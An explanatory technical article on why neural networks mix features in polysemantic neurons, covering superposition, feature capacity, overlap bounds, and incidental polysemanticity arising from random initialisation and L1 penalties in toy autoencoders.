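# Why neural networks with room to spare still mix features: capacity, initialisation and regularisation

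## Features, neurons and what it means to have room to spare

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number, called a weight, and adds up the results. It then usually passes the sum through a nonlinear function, often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the right answers on a set of examples.

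Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, would have a much easier job if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Some neurons come close, such as the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1 that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites. Many others respond to several unrelated features. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles (and maybe boats), and one in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "lame", and some prepositions. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while neurons that respond to only one feature are called monosemantic.

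When a network has more features than neurons, some neurons have to represent several features. This crowding is the best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons, but it can't be the only one, because they also appear in small artificial networks where researchers can count the features and know there are enough neurons for all of them. Strict definitions of "feature" and "room" help in looking for other causes.

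### Features as directions

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three: any function of the input, any property of the input that a human would understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the third, while admitting that it is slightly circular. It is also awkward for studying mixing, because it assumes that a wide enough network will dedicate neurons to features, which is the claim in question. A more neutral definition is a property of the input that the network could represent separately. Toy models avoid the problem because their features are the known input variables.

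Write n for the number of features and m for the width, the number of neurons in the layer under study. The activations of that layer form a vector h with m entries. The usual assumption is that each feature i has its own direction W_i in this space, and that the layer adds the directions up in proportion to how strongly each feature is present:

h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … + x_n W_n

where x_i is the value of feature i. This is an assumption about networks, with a good deal of evidence behind it but also exceptions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, cite work on language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions.

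The simplest way to read feature i back out of h is to take the inner product W_i · h. If W_i has length 1, the result is x_i plus interference, which is the sum of (W_i · W_j) x_j over every other feature j. The interference is zero when the directions are at right angles. If two directions of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, their inner product is 1/2, so when feature 2 is fully on and feature 1 is off, the readout for feature 1 is still 1/2.

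A space with m dimensions has at most m directions that are all at right angles to one another. If a layer represents more than m features in that space, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition, and it makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) presents this as a pigeonhole argument, since features that outnumber the neurons cannot each have their own neuron. Networks can tolerate the interference between overlapping features if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active, and if a nonlinearity such as the ReLU removes small errors.

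### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons by the pigeonhole argument, but polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two features and two neurons, where each neuron can respond to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

If two features have directions W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0, 1), neuron 1 carries only feature 1 and neuron 2 carries only feature 2, so both neurons are monosemantic. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives W_1 = (0.71, 0.71) and W_2 = (−0.71, 0.71), where 0.71 is short for 1/√2. The activation of neuron 1 is then 0.71 (x_1 − x_2) and that of neuron 2 is 0.71 (x_1 + x_2). Each neuron now responds to both features, so looked at individually, both are polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so W_1 · h gives exactly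 x_1 and W_2 · h gives exactly x_2. The features don't interfere and no information is lost. This is not superposition, because two dimensions are enough to give two features perpendicular directions.

The rotation matters only if the layer has a privileged basis, which is a set of axes, usually the neurons, that the architecture, a penalty or the optimiser singles out. In a purely linear layer, nothing singles out the neurons. One can rotate the hidden vectors, build the reverse rotation into the next layer's weights, and get the same outputs. Elhage and colleagues prefer to reserve the word "neuron" for privileged axes, since there is no reason to expect other axes to mean anything.

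Adding a ReLU to the two hidden neurons breaks the symmetry. With the original directions, the ReLU leaves features that are never negative unchanged. With the rotated directions, an input with both features at 1 gives hidden activations (0, 1.41). An input with feature 1 at 0 and feature 2 at 2 gives (−1.41, 1.41), which the ReLU also turns into (0, 1.41), so the two inputs become indistinguishable. A privileged basis therefore makes features more likely to line up with neurons, though it doesn't guarantee that they will.

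### Three things "enough capacity" can mean

People who call a network large may have quite different resources in mind.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights, and a network is overparameterised when it has more of them than it needs to fit its training data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) demonstrated this by replacing every label in an image dataset with a random one, so that a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. The ordinary training procedure, with unchanged settings, still reached a perfect fit.

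A layer has **enough dimensions for the features** when m is at least n. Each feature can then have a direction at right angles to all the others, as Black and colleagues note. An overparameterised network doesn't necessarily meet this condition. For example, a layer of 100 neurons that receives 1,000 input features and feeds a single output has about 100,000 weights. That is far more than it needs to fit 500 labelled examples, but it has 900 too few dimensions to give each feature its own.

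A layer may need more neurons to compute with its features than to hold them. For example, the straightforward way to output the absolute value of each feature is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which takes two neurons per feature. A layer with as many neurons as features (m = n) can therefore hold every feature but has only half the neurons this circuit needs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) makes this distinction in its definitions, where a layer "computes in superposition" if it has fewer neurons than the output features it computes.

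Computing features can take far more neurons than representing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logical operations, the number of neurons needed to compute k features grows at least as fast as √(k log k). Representing k features can take as few as log k neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would need at least roughly 3,700 neurons to compute but could be represented with about 14. The lower bound applies to a network design that must be able to handle every task in a family, and Shi and colleagues note that a single specialised function may need fewer neurons.

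Feature mixing is most interesting when the number of neurons, m, is at least the number of features, n, and the outputs are simple enough that one neuron per feature would do, because crowding can't explain the mixing. Outside toy models, it is hard to check whether m is at least n, because the features of a real network are usually unknown.

### A perfect fit leaves the representation open

Training a network to zero error does not determine how the features sit in its hidden layer. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) works this out exactly for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. Call the first layer's weights A and the second layer's B, so that the output is B A x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing A with Q A and B with B Q⁻¹ leaves the outputs exactly the same, while the hidden activations can change almost arbitrarily. In one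 example, a network that places items in a hierarchy still solves its task perfectly with weights chosen so that the items' hidden vectors trace the outline of an elephant.

Good performance on new data doesn't determine the hidden representation either, and neither does robustness to input noise. Braun and colleagues show that choosing the perfect solution with the smallest total squared weight makes the representation unique up to rotation and reflection. But a rotation can turn two monosemantic neurons into two polysemantic ones. Their proofs cover linear networks, which have no privileged basis, though in their simulations the same principles persist in nonlinear networks.

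A small nonlinear example makes the freedom concrete. It comes from *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary research report, and uses an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its own input. Its output is

ReLU(W Wᵀ x)

where W has n rows and m columns, and row i is the vector W_i. The training inputs are one-hot: one feature is at 1 and all the others are at 0. When feature i is on, the hidden activations are just W_i, and output number j is ReLU(W_j · W_i). For a perfect answer, output i has to be 1 and every other output has to be 0. So the network is exact whenever each W_i has length 1 and no two of them have a positive inner product. The inner products needn't be zero, because the ReLU on the output wipes out negative ones.

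With two features and two neurons, W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0, 1) satisfy the conditions. So do W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (−1, 0), where neuron 1 carries both features, one as a positive activation and the other as a negative activation, and neuron 2 does nothing. When feature 1 is on, the sums before the ReLU are 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns them into the correct output, 1 and 0. Any pair of directions between 90 and 180 degrees apart also satisfies the conditions, including the pair rotated by 45 degrees. In a larger network, any mixture of neurons carrying two features, one feature or none works.

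| Directions of the two features | Neurons (m) | Polysemantic neurons | Inner product | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | none | 0 | no |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | 2 | both | 0 | no |
| (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 2 | one, the other idle | −1 | no |
| 1 and −1 | 1 | the only one | −1 | yes |

All four rows reproduce the one-hot inputs perfectly. The last two differ only in an idle neuron, yet in one of them sharing was forced and in the other it wasn't. When neurons become polysemantic although there were enough of them for every feature, the standard term is incidental polysemanticity. (Usage varies here. The definition that Shi and colleagues adopt asks for overlapping directions and for a decoder that can recover the features, so it would count the third row as superposition too.)

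The solutions differ on inputs outside the training set. When both features are on at once, the one-feature-per-neuron network returns (1, 1), while in the shared arrangement the two contributions cancel and the network returns (0, 0). One-hot training never includes such an input, so the sharing causes no error on the training data.

Simple penalties on the weights don't single out one solution either. Every perfect solution has vectors of length 1, so the total squared weight is always n. A penalty on the sum of absolute values rules out the rotated pair, whose vectors each have a sum of 1.41, and in that sense it creates a privileged basis. But (1, 0) and (−1, 0) both have a sum of 1. Where training starts and the path it takes determine which of the two arrangements a network ends up with.

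### How training arrives at one solution

The loss is a single number that measures the network's error on the training examples. Gradient descent is the basic training procedure. At each step, it computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Most practical methods are variations on gradient descent.

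Initialisation is the choice of starting values for the weights. These are usually small random numbers, because neurons that started out identical would receive identical updates and stay identical. The typical size of these numbers is the initialisation scale. It affects what the network learns as well as how fast it trains, since with large initial weights the hidden features may barely change from their random start.

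Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. For plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so among solutions that fit equally well, it favours those with smaller weights.

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some perfect-fit solutions rather than others without any explicit penalty. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is (w_1 + w_2 − 2)^2, so any weights that sum to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent always changes both weights by the same amount, because they affect the sum equally. Starting from (0, 0), it therefore ends at (1, 1), the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Starting from (1, −1), it ends at (2, 0), so the starting point alone determines which solution it reaches. Adding a little weight decay gradually shrinks the difference between the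 weights to zero, and both runs then end just short of (1, 1).

Real networks offer far more choice. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) notes that overparameterised networks have infinitely many solutions with zero training error. According to *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021), theorists can say exactly how the initialisation scale determines which solution gradient descent reaches in some simple models. Most of this research set out to explain why trained networks do well on new data, as the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes, rather than why they mix features. A solution can do well on new data whether or not its neurons are polysemantic.

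Several possible causes of feature mixing remain. The layer may have too few dimensions, or too few neurons for what it has to compute. Two features may happen to align with the same neuron at initialisation, and training may then strengthen the overlap. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, argue that mixing can arise this way and find that both regularisation (a penalty added to the loss) and noise in the neurons can produce it. The initial weights may be so large that the hidden features stay close to their random mixture. In networks less symmetrical than the autoencoder above, weight decay may penalise a merged solution less than a separate one. Penalties on activations, or random noise during training, may change which arrangements are stable. Gradient descent may also tend to produce mixed solutions without any penalty. Several of these causes can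 operate in the same network, and Lecomte and colleagues present their explanation as an addition to crowding rather than a replacement for it.

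## Mixing forced by too few dimensions

When features outnumber dimensions, a network can either make them overlap or ignore the ones it has no room for. If it ignores some, the remaining features can each have their own neuron. Elhage and colleagues built a small network to find out when overlap works better than ignoring features.

### The toy model of superposition

The input is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a hidden vector h with m entries by adding up the features' directions, and then tries to recover it. Output j is

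ReLU(W_j · h + b_j)

where b_j is an adjustable constant called a bias. Each feature also has an importance I_j, a fixed number that multiplies its squared error in the loss.

A network with two dimensions for five features represents more of them as they become sparser. When every feature is always active, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and doesn't represent the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents all but the least important feature, arranging the four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

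A version of the network without the ReLU never does this. Its loss is approximately

Σ_i I_i (1 − |W_i|^2)^2 + Σ_(i≠j) I_j (W_i · W_j)^2

The first sum falls as the network represents more features, and the second measures interference. Elhage and colleagues note that representing more than m features never helps in this linear case. The ReLU changes the second sum. If only feature i is active, with value 1, the error it causes in output j becomes ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)^2, so a negative overlap causes no error. With a slightly negative bias, small positive overlaps cause no error either.

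The remaining loss comes from inputs where several features are active at once. The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. If the network ignores feature 2, its best constant output for that feature is the feature's average value, and the loss is I_2 (p/3 − p^2/4). If the features instead get the directions 1 and −1, there is no error unless both are active, which happens with probability p^2. Both outputs are then too low by the smaller of the two feature values. The square of that smaller value averages 1/6, so the loss is (I_1 + I_2) p^2/6.

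For two equally important features, sharing therefore gives a lower loss than ignoring one of them when p is below 4/7. If feature 2 is only a tenth as important as feature 1, p must be below 0.16. The loss from ignoring a feature is roughly proportional to p, while the loss from sharing is proportional to p^2, so sparsity strongly favours sharing. At p = 0.01, with equal importance, the loss from sharing is about a hundredth of the loss from ignoring one feature.

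Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance and found the boundaries between arrangements to be about as sharp as this kind of calculation suggests. A small change in sparsity or importance can change which arrangement is best. If the second feature is important enough, the network uses the dimension for that feature alone and drops the first.

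This model's hidden layer has no ReLU and therefore no privileged basis. To study individual neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to that layer and used ten features and five neurons. As sparsity rose, the neurons went from monosemantic to polysemantic, and at some levels the same network had both kinds. For each level, they trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss. The experiment is therefore evidence about the best arrangement rather than the result of a single training run, although they say that typical solutions were often similar.

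### How much of a dimension each feature gets

The fraction of a dimension that a feature occupies is its capacity:

C_i = |W_i|^4 / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)^2

The sum in the denominator includes j = i, so a feature that overlaps with no other feature has capacity 1. Overlap lowers a feature's capacity, and a feature that the network ignores has capacity 0. Elhage and colleagues introduced this quantity as "dimensionality". In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues turned it into a theory of how a network should divide up its dimensions.

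Three features represented by unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other in a plane have pairwise inner products of −1/2. Each feature's capacity is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3, and the three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Two features with opposite signs on one neuron have capacity 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 each, which adds up to 1. If the layer has a second, unused neuron, the sum is still 1, although it could be 2.

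| Arrangement | Dimensions (m) | Capacity of each feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three features at 120 degrees | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Four features as a regular tetrahedron | 3 | 3/4 | 3 |
| Five features as a regular pentagon | 2 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Two opposite features on one neuron | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two opposite features, with a second neuron idle | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two perpendicular features, rotated 45 degrees from the neurons | 2 | 1 | 2 |

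The sum can never exceed m. The inner products W_i · W_j form an n-by-n table G, and dividing column i by its length gives a unit vector u_i whose i-th entry, squared, is C_i. Because the directions are in m dimensions, all the columns of G lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. Since u_i is in that subspace, its i-th entry can't be larger than the length of the i-th axis's projection onto the subspace. The squared lengths of these projections add up to the dimension of the subspace, which is at most m.

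Scherlis and colleagues show that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity C_i is the squared correlation between feature i and its simple readout W_i · h. A capacity of 1/2 therefore means this readout accounts for half of the feature's variance. A nonlinear readout can do much better. Shi and colleagues point out that with two sparse features in one dimension, every linear readout leaves at least half of the variance unexplained, while a ReLU readout approaches perfect recovery as the features get sparser.

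The last row of the table shows that capacity can't distinguish polysemantic neurons of this kind from monosemantic ones, because capacity depends only on the overlap between features.

### When sharing is optimal

If giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss, the best network uses its total capacity of m and puts each extra bit wherever it lowers the loss most. When the returns diminish, several features get fractions of a dimension. When the returns increase, it is better to give some features a full dimension and others nothing.

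To find out which case applies, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model in which the network has to compute a weighted sum of squares, v_1 x_1^2 + … + v_n x_n^2. Each neuron squares its input, and the output adds up the results plus a constant. The expected loss is

(K − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|^2 − v_i)^2 + 2 Σ_(i≠j) (W_i · W_j)^2

K is the kurtosis of a feature x, which is the average of x^4 when x has mean 0 and variance 1. It is 3 for a normal distribution and high for a feature that is usually near zero and occasionally large. The larger K is, the more the first sum matters compared with interference.

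Sharing is optimal only if K is above 3. In that case a feature gets its own dimension if v_i is above a threshold λ, drops out if v_i is below 2λ/(K − 1), and gets a fraction of a dimension in between. The value of λ follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to m. As K approaches 3 the interval for sharing closes, and from there down the m features with the largest v_i each get a dimension while the rest get nothing. (At exactly 3 there can be ties. With equally important features, any division that uses the whole budget is equally good.)

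For features that are active with probability p and then uniformly distributed around zero, K is 1.8/p, so it exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. With p = 0.1, K is 18. If six such features share three dimensions and are equally important, each gets half a dimension. If one feature's importance changes while the others stay at 1, it gets its own dimension once its importance reaches about 2.1, and it is not represented below about 0.18.

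The number 3 may not hold for other networks, because the derivation assumes that the features are independent, that they all have the same distribution with mean 0, and that the neurons compute squares, which the network adds into one output. When Scherlis and colleagues trained networks with ReLU and with its smoother relative GeLU, they saw the same general pattern, with abrupt switching at mild sparsity and gradual sharing at high sparsity. The model of Elhage and colleagues behaved somewhat differently. Capacities stayed near 1/2 over a wide range, and with six features in three dimensions, even a feature orders of magnitude more important than the rest could end up sharing.

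### How much overlap is unavoidable

If n vectors of length 1 live in m dimensions and n exceeds m, then at least one pair has an overlap of

|W_i · W_j| ≥ √((n − m) / (m (n − 1)))

This is the Welch–Rankin bound, which *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses to analyse the toy model. It follows from the table G, whose diagonal entries are all 1. The eigenvalues of G therefore add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero, so the squares of all the entries add up to at least n^2/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and averaging over the other n(n − 1) gives a mean squared overlap of at least (n − m)/(m (n − 1)), and the largest squared overlap is at least this mean.

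For three features in two dimensions the bound is 1/2, which vectors at 120 degrees achieve. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it is only 0.03. This is why large layers can hold far more features than neurons, as long as few features are active together. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* gives an example of what happens when too many are active. If the three vectors at 120 degrees stand for red, green and blue, equal amounts of all three cancel out, so white and black get the same representation. If at most two of the three are present, each mixture has its own representation.

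The bound concerns features that the network does represent. To study how many it represents at each width, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 features, of which 50 were active on average. All the features were equally important and equally frequent, yet in narrow layers they split into a group with substantial directions and a group with almost none. Since the features were interchangeable, which ones dropped out must have depended on the random initialisation or on chance during training, not on the data. As the width grew, more features joined the first group until every feature had a direction.

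The critical width for this transition grows roughly as a log(n/a), where a is the average number of active features. With a = 50 and n = 10,000, this is about 265, up to a constant factor. Below the critical width, the error comes mostly from ignored features and depends little on m. Above it, the error comes from interference and falls roughly as 1/m. When some features are more frequent than others, the rare ones get directions last, which raises the critical width.

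Crowding therefore has two thresholds, which can be far apart. With more than a few hundred neurons, this network represents every feature, but it would need 10,000 to give each feature its own dimension. Guo and colleagues found that even below the critical width, the network represented more features than it had dimensions. So a wider layer can represent more features without becoming any less polysemantic.

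### Why a layer can be more crowded than it looks

Comparing m with n is fair if the layer only has to pass features along, but n can be the wrong number to use when the layer also has to compute something.

Computing absolute values is an example, because each feature needs two neurons. A network with 100 neurons for 100 features can compute some of the absolute values exactly and neglect the rest, or compute more of them with shared neurons and accept some interference. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on this task and report that they can learn to compute absolute values in superposition. Polysemantic neurons in such a layer would result from crowding, even though the layer has as many neurons as input features.

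Adler and Shavit make the same point for whole families of tasks with their lower bound. Shi and colleagues describe these tasks as sparse and Boolean, meaning that inputs and outputs are true or false and few are true at once. The bound doesn't give the number of neurons that a particular trained network needs, so it can't show that a given layer has room to spare.

The width needed also depends on how the next layer reads the features. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map needs a width that grows almost as k^2 to recover every combination of k active features. More complex decoding methods, which search for the sparsest explanation of the activations, can succeed with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

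A network may also use its dimensions to store training examples instead of features. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, trained the toy model on small datasets, with 10,000 features and two dimensions. The feature directions looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example, so the network had memorised the examples instead of learning features. With datasets of several thousand examples, five features formed a pentagon and the network mostly ignored the others. In a follow-up experiment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found that the network switched from memorising examples to learning features when each feature had appeared roughly ten times. These results show that neurons can look polysemantic because the researcher is looking for features while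 the network is storing examples, each of which combines several features. They don't show that memorisation causes mixing when m is at least n, because these networks had far more features than dimensions.

### What the account predicts as m passes n

If the layer only has to pass the features along, one neuron per feature is enough, and the forced overlap shrinks gradually to zero as neurons are added. For 100 features, the bound is about 0.1 with 50 neurons, about 0.01 with 99, and zero with 100. With 100 or more neurons, every feature can have capacity 1.

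The loss functions also favour the unmixed solution once there are enough dimensions for it. In the model of Scherlis and colleagues, the loss reaches zero only if every inner product between different features is zero. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, perpendicular directions of length 1 with zero biases reproduce every input exactly, while two features in opposite directions still produce errors whenever both are active. If too few dimensions were the only cause of mixing, well-trained networks should therefore stop overlapping their features at m = n. Widening the layer past n tests this prediction.

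If too few dimensions force the mixing, the data should also influence which features mix. When Elhage and colleagues made some features likely to occur together, the network tended to give them perpendicular directions, and it more often let features interfere if they never occurred together. Separate training runs on the same data should then tend to group the same kinds of features. If the groupings differ at random from run to run, even though the data favour particular ones, chance collisions at the start of training become a more likely explanation.

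The account does not cover several kinds of mixing, including mixing caused by rotation. When squaring neurons add into a single output, as in the model of Scherlis and colleagues, rotating all the directions together does not change the result. The neurons can therefore be polysemantic at any width, even if no features overlap. Scherlis and colleagues explicitly set this cause aside.

Two features can also share a neuron, in opposite directions, with little or no error. There is no error with one-hot inputs, and very little if the features rarely occur together. If each is active only 1% of the time, independently of the other, sharing adds about 0.00003 to the loss, compared with 0.0033 for ignoring one feature. Giving each feature its own neuron is still better, but the difference in loss is so small that it pushes training only weakly toward that arrangement.

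The account also describes the best arrangements, which training doesn't always reach. Elhage and colleagues had to train some of their two-dimensional models repeatedly and keep the best run, because gradient descent often settled on a worse geometry. A network with m ≥ n can likewise end up with two features on one neuron and another neuron idle, leaving its total capacity lower than it could be. Too few dimensions can't be the reason for this mixing, since the idle neuron could represent one of the two features.

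## Features that land on the same neuron by chance

Lecomte and colleagues trace incidental polysemanticity to the random starting weights. Before training, each feature has slightly larger weights on some neurons than on others. If training strengthens the largest weight and removes the rest, the feature ends up on whichever neuron had the largest weight at the start. Two features can easily start with their largest weights on the same neuron.

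Their example is the one-hot autoencoder, ReLU(W Wᵀ x), with at least as many neurons as features. *Incidental polysemanticity*, a report by members of the same group, works out which of the autoencoder's perfect solutions training reaches.

### Three forces on a feature's weights

The starting weights are independent random numbers with mean 0 and a typical size of about 1/√m. This gives every feature vector W_i roughly the same length at any width. The loss includes an L1 penalty on the hidden activations, which is a small constant λ times the sum of their absolute values. When feature i is on, the hidden activations are just W_i, so its penalty is λ|W_i|_1, where |W_i|_1 is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The loss is therefore

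Σ_i [ (1 − |W_i|^2)^2 + Σ_(j≠i) ReLU(W_i · W_j)^2 + λ |W_i|_1 ]

If the steps of gradient descent are very small, W_i changes at the rate

(1 − |W_i|^2) W_i − Σ_(j≠i) ReLU(W_i · W_j) W_j − λ sign(W_i)

where sign(W_i) replaces each positive weight with 1 and each negative weight with −1. (This leaves out a factor of 4, which only rescales λ and the training time.)

The first term stretches W_i until it has length 1. The second pushes W_i away from every feature vector less than 90 degrees from it. The third moves every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed, whatever its size.

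Early in training, the repulsion between features is weak if there are many more neurons (m) than features (n). Two random feature vectors have an inner product of about 1/√m, whose square is about 1/m, so n features together contribute about n/m. The growth term doesn't shrink as the layer gets wider. This comparison ignores constant factors, so it is not much use when m = n, where the two forces may be similar in size.

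### Why each feature ends up on one neuron

Without the repulsion, a weight of absolute value w grows at the rate (1 − |W_i|^2) w − λ. This is zero at the threshold

θ = λ / (1 − |W_i|^2)

Weights above θ grow, while weights below it shrink to zero and stay there, because the stretching force is proportional to the weight and the penalty's force is constant.

For example, suppose λ is 0.03 and a feature has weights of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 on three neurons. The squared length is 0.9, so the threshold is 0.03/(1 − 0.9) = 0.3. The first two weights grow and the third shrinks. As the vector gets longer, the threshold rises. When the squared length reaches 0.95, the threshold is 0.6, and the second weight, now about 0.51, is shrinking too. Eventually only the first weight is left, at about 0.985, just short of 1 because the penalty still pulls it towards zero.

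The same thing happens with any number of neurons. The length of W_i soon settles where the stretching and the penalty nearly balance, and θ is then approximately |W_i|^2 / |W_i|_1, an average of the absolute weights in which larger weights count for more. Unless all the remaining weights are equal, the smallest is below this average and the largest is above it, so weights keep disappearing until one remains.

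The starting weights determine which one. The penalty takes the same amount from every nonzero weight, so it cancels out of the difference between two of them, and that difference grows at a rate of (1 − |W_i|^2) times its current size. The weights therefore never change rank. The number of nonzero weights falls roughly as 1/(λt)^2 with training time t and reaches one after a time of order 1/λ. A weaker penalty makes this slower but leaves the same neuron with the feature. (The penalty can't be too strong, though, or all the weights start below the threshold and die.)

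### Counting the collisions

The repulsion matters once two features have lost most of their weights and still share a neuron. If their weights on that neuron have opposite signs, the inner product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. No force then pushes the features apart, so both can stay. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a benign collision.

If the two weights have the same sign, the collision is malign and both shrink. With weights of 0.6 and 0.5, the inner product is 0.3, so the repulsion acts on the first weight with strength 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and on the second with strength 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The smaller weight gets the stronger push and usually drops to zero first. Its feature then has to rely on one of its surviving weights.

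By symmetry, two given features have the same strongest neuron with probability 1/m. Half of these collisions have opposite signs, which leaves a probability of 1/(2m) per pair. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is approximately

n^2 / (4m)

For 256 features, this gives:

| Neurons (m) | Pairs of features with the same strongest neuron | Predicted polysemantic neurons | Share of all neurons |
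|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 0.1% |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 | 0.006% |

Doubling the width only halves the number of polysemantic neurons. Mixing caused by a shortage of neurons can disappear once there are as many neurons as features (m = n), but chance collisions persist until the number of neurons is comparable to the square of the number of features.

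Lecomte's group trained the autoencoder with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* reports that the number of polysemantic neurons followed the n^2/m trend, and that 1/4 was a fairly accurate constant. Every weight ended up at zero or close to 1 or −1, so the polysemantic neurons were easy to identify.

The agreement is easier to explain in wide layers than at m = n, because the formula counts pairs of features rather than neurons. A neuron that is the strongest one for two features with positive weights and one with a negative weight counts as two opposite-sign pairs but can become only one polysemantic neuron. Counting only neurons that start out strongest for at least one feature of each sign gives about 40 instead of the formula's 64 at m = 256, and about 14 instead of 16 at m = 1,024. Features that lose malign collisions can then collide with others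 elsewhere, which may make up the difference, but the theory makes no prediction about this. Its firm results cover the first and third forces without the repulsion, and the authors list as an open problem how likely a feature's largest weight is to stay the largest.

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a similar threshold for sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers train to break another network's activations down into features. It proves that with at least n^2 neurons, random initialisation will very probably provide a separate, well-aligned neuron for each of the n features. The result is about starting points, so it doesn't give the number of neurons that end up polysemantic, and it doesn't show that a narrower layer must fail.

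Since n^2 neurons is impractical for most networks, *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests repairing shared neurons after training. The procedure is to duplicate a polysemantic neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train a bit longer. The authors hope that each copy will take over one feature. In their toy model, this should work about half the time, because each feature would settle on one of the two copies at random, and both would end up on the same copy in half of the cases. Repeating the procedure would separate more features.

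### Features that occur together

In one-hot training, two features are never active at once, so a benign collision doesn't increase the loss. A commenter on the post argued that the result probably depends heavily on this one-hot setup, and predicted that if each feature were on independently with a reasonable probability, polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero with frequent enough features and long enough training.

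The authors agreed that the result depends on how often features occur together. They replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely do so in practice, so they expected chance collisions to survive most of the time. Neither side had tested its prediction, and the commenter wanted an experiment that varied this frequency.

The commenter is right about the direction of the effect. Sharing a neuron causes errors when both features are on, so separating them lowers the loss. But it isn't clear that longer training would separate them. Suppose features 1 and 2 share a neuron, and the penalty has reduced every weight of a second neuron to zero. The second neuron is then inactive on every input, and its zero outgoing weights pass no error signal back to it. Its gradient is therefore zero for any training data, and under plain gradient descent the penalty keeps it idle however long training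 continues.

Co-occurrence would have to separate the features earlier, while they still have nonzero weights on other neurons. How often this happened would depend on how frequently the features co-occur relative to the strength of the penalty. If they are rarely on together, the pressure to separate them is weak, and the penalty may remove their weights on other neurons first.

Co-occurrence can also encourage mixing. If two features are always on together, the autoencoder can give both of them a weight of 0.71 on the same neuron. The neuron's activation is then 1.41, and both outputs have the correct value, 0.71 × 1.41 = 1. The penalty for sharing is 1.41λ, compared with 2λ for separate neurons. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) comes to a related conclusion about sparse autoencoders, which have to reconstruct activations accurately under a limit on how much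 information they use. It attributes polysemanticity in them to features that are likely to be on together, whether or not they are positively correlated. More co-occurrence therefore won't always produce cleaner neurons, though this doesn't refute the commenter, whose prediction was about independent features in a different network.

### The penalty and the linear hidden layer

The same commenter asked why the experiment needed an L1 penalty, since opposite-sign collisions don't increase the loss without one and removing it might make every neuron even more polysemantic. The authors agreed that every neuron would then have a nonzero weight for every feature. But they added that the network would also behave identically under any rotation of its hidden layer, so there would be no reason to look at individual neurons rather than the angles between features. The commenter accepted this.

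In the experiment, the penalty therefore both gives the layer a privileged basis and concentrates each feature on one neuron. The authors acknowledge that L1 penalties are not very common and aren't the main reason modern networks have privileged bases. They suggest studying whether nonlinear activation functions and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, concentrate features similarly.

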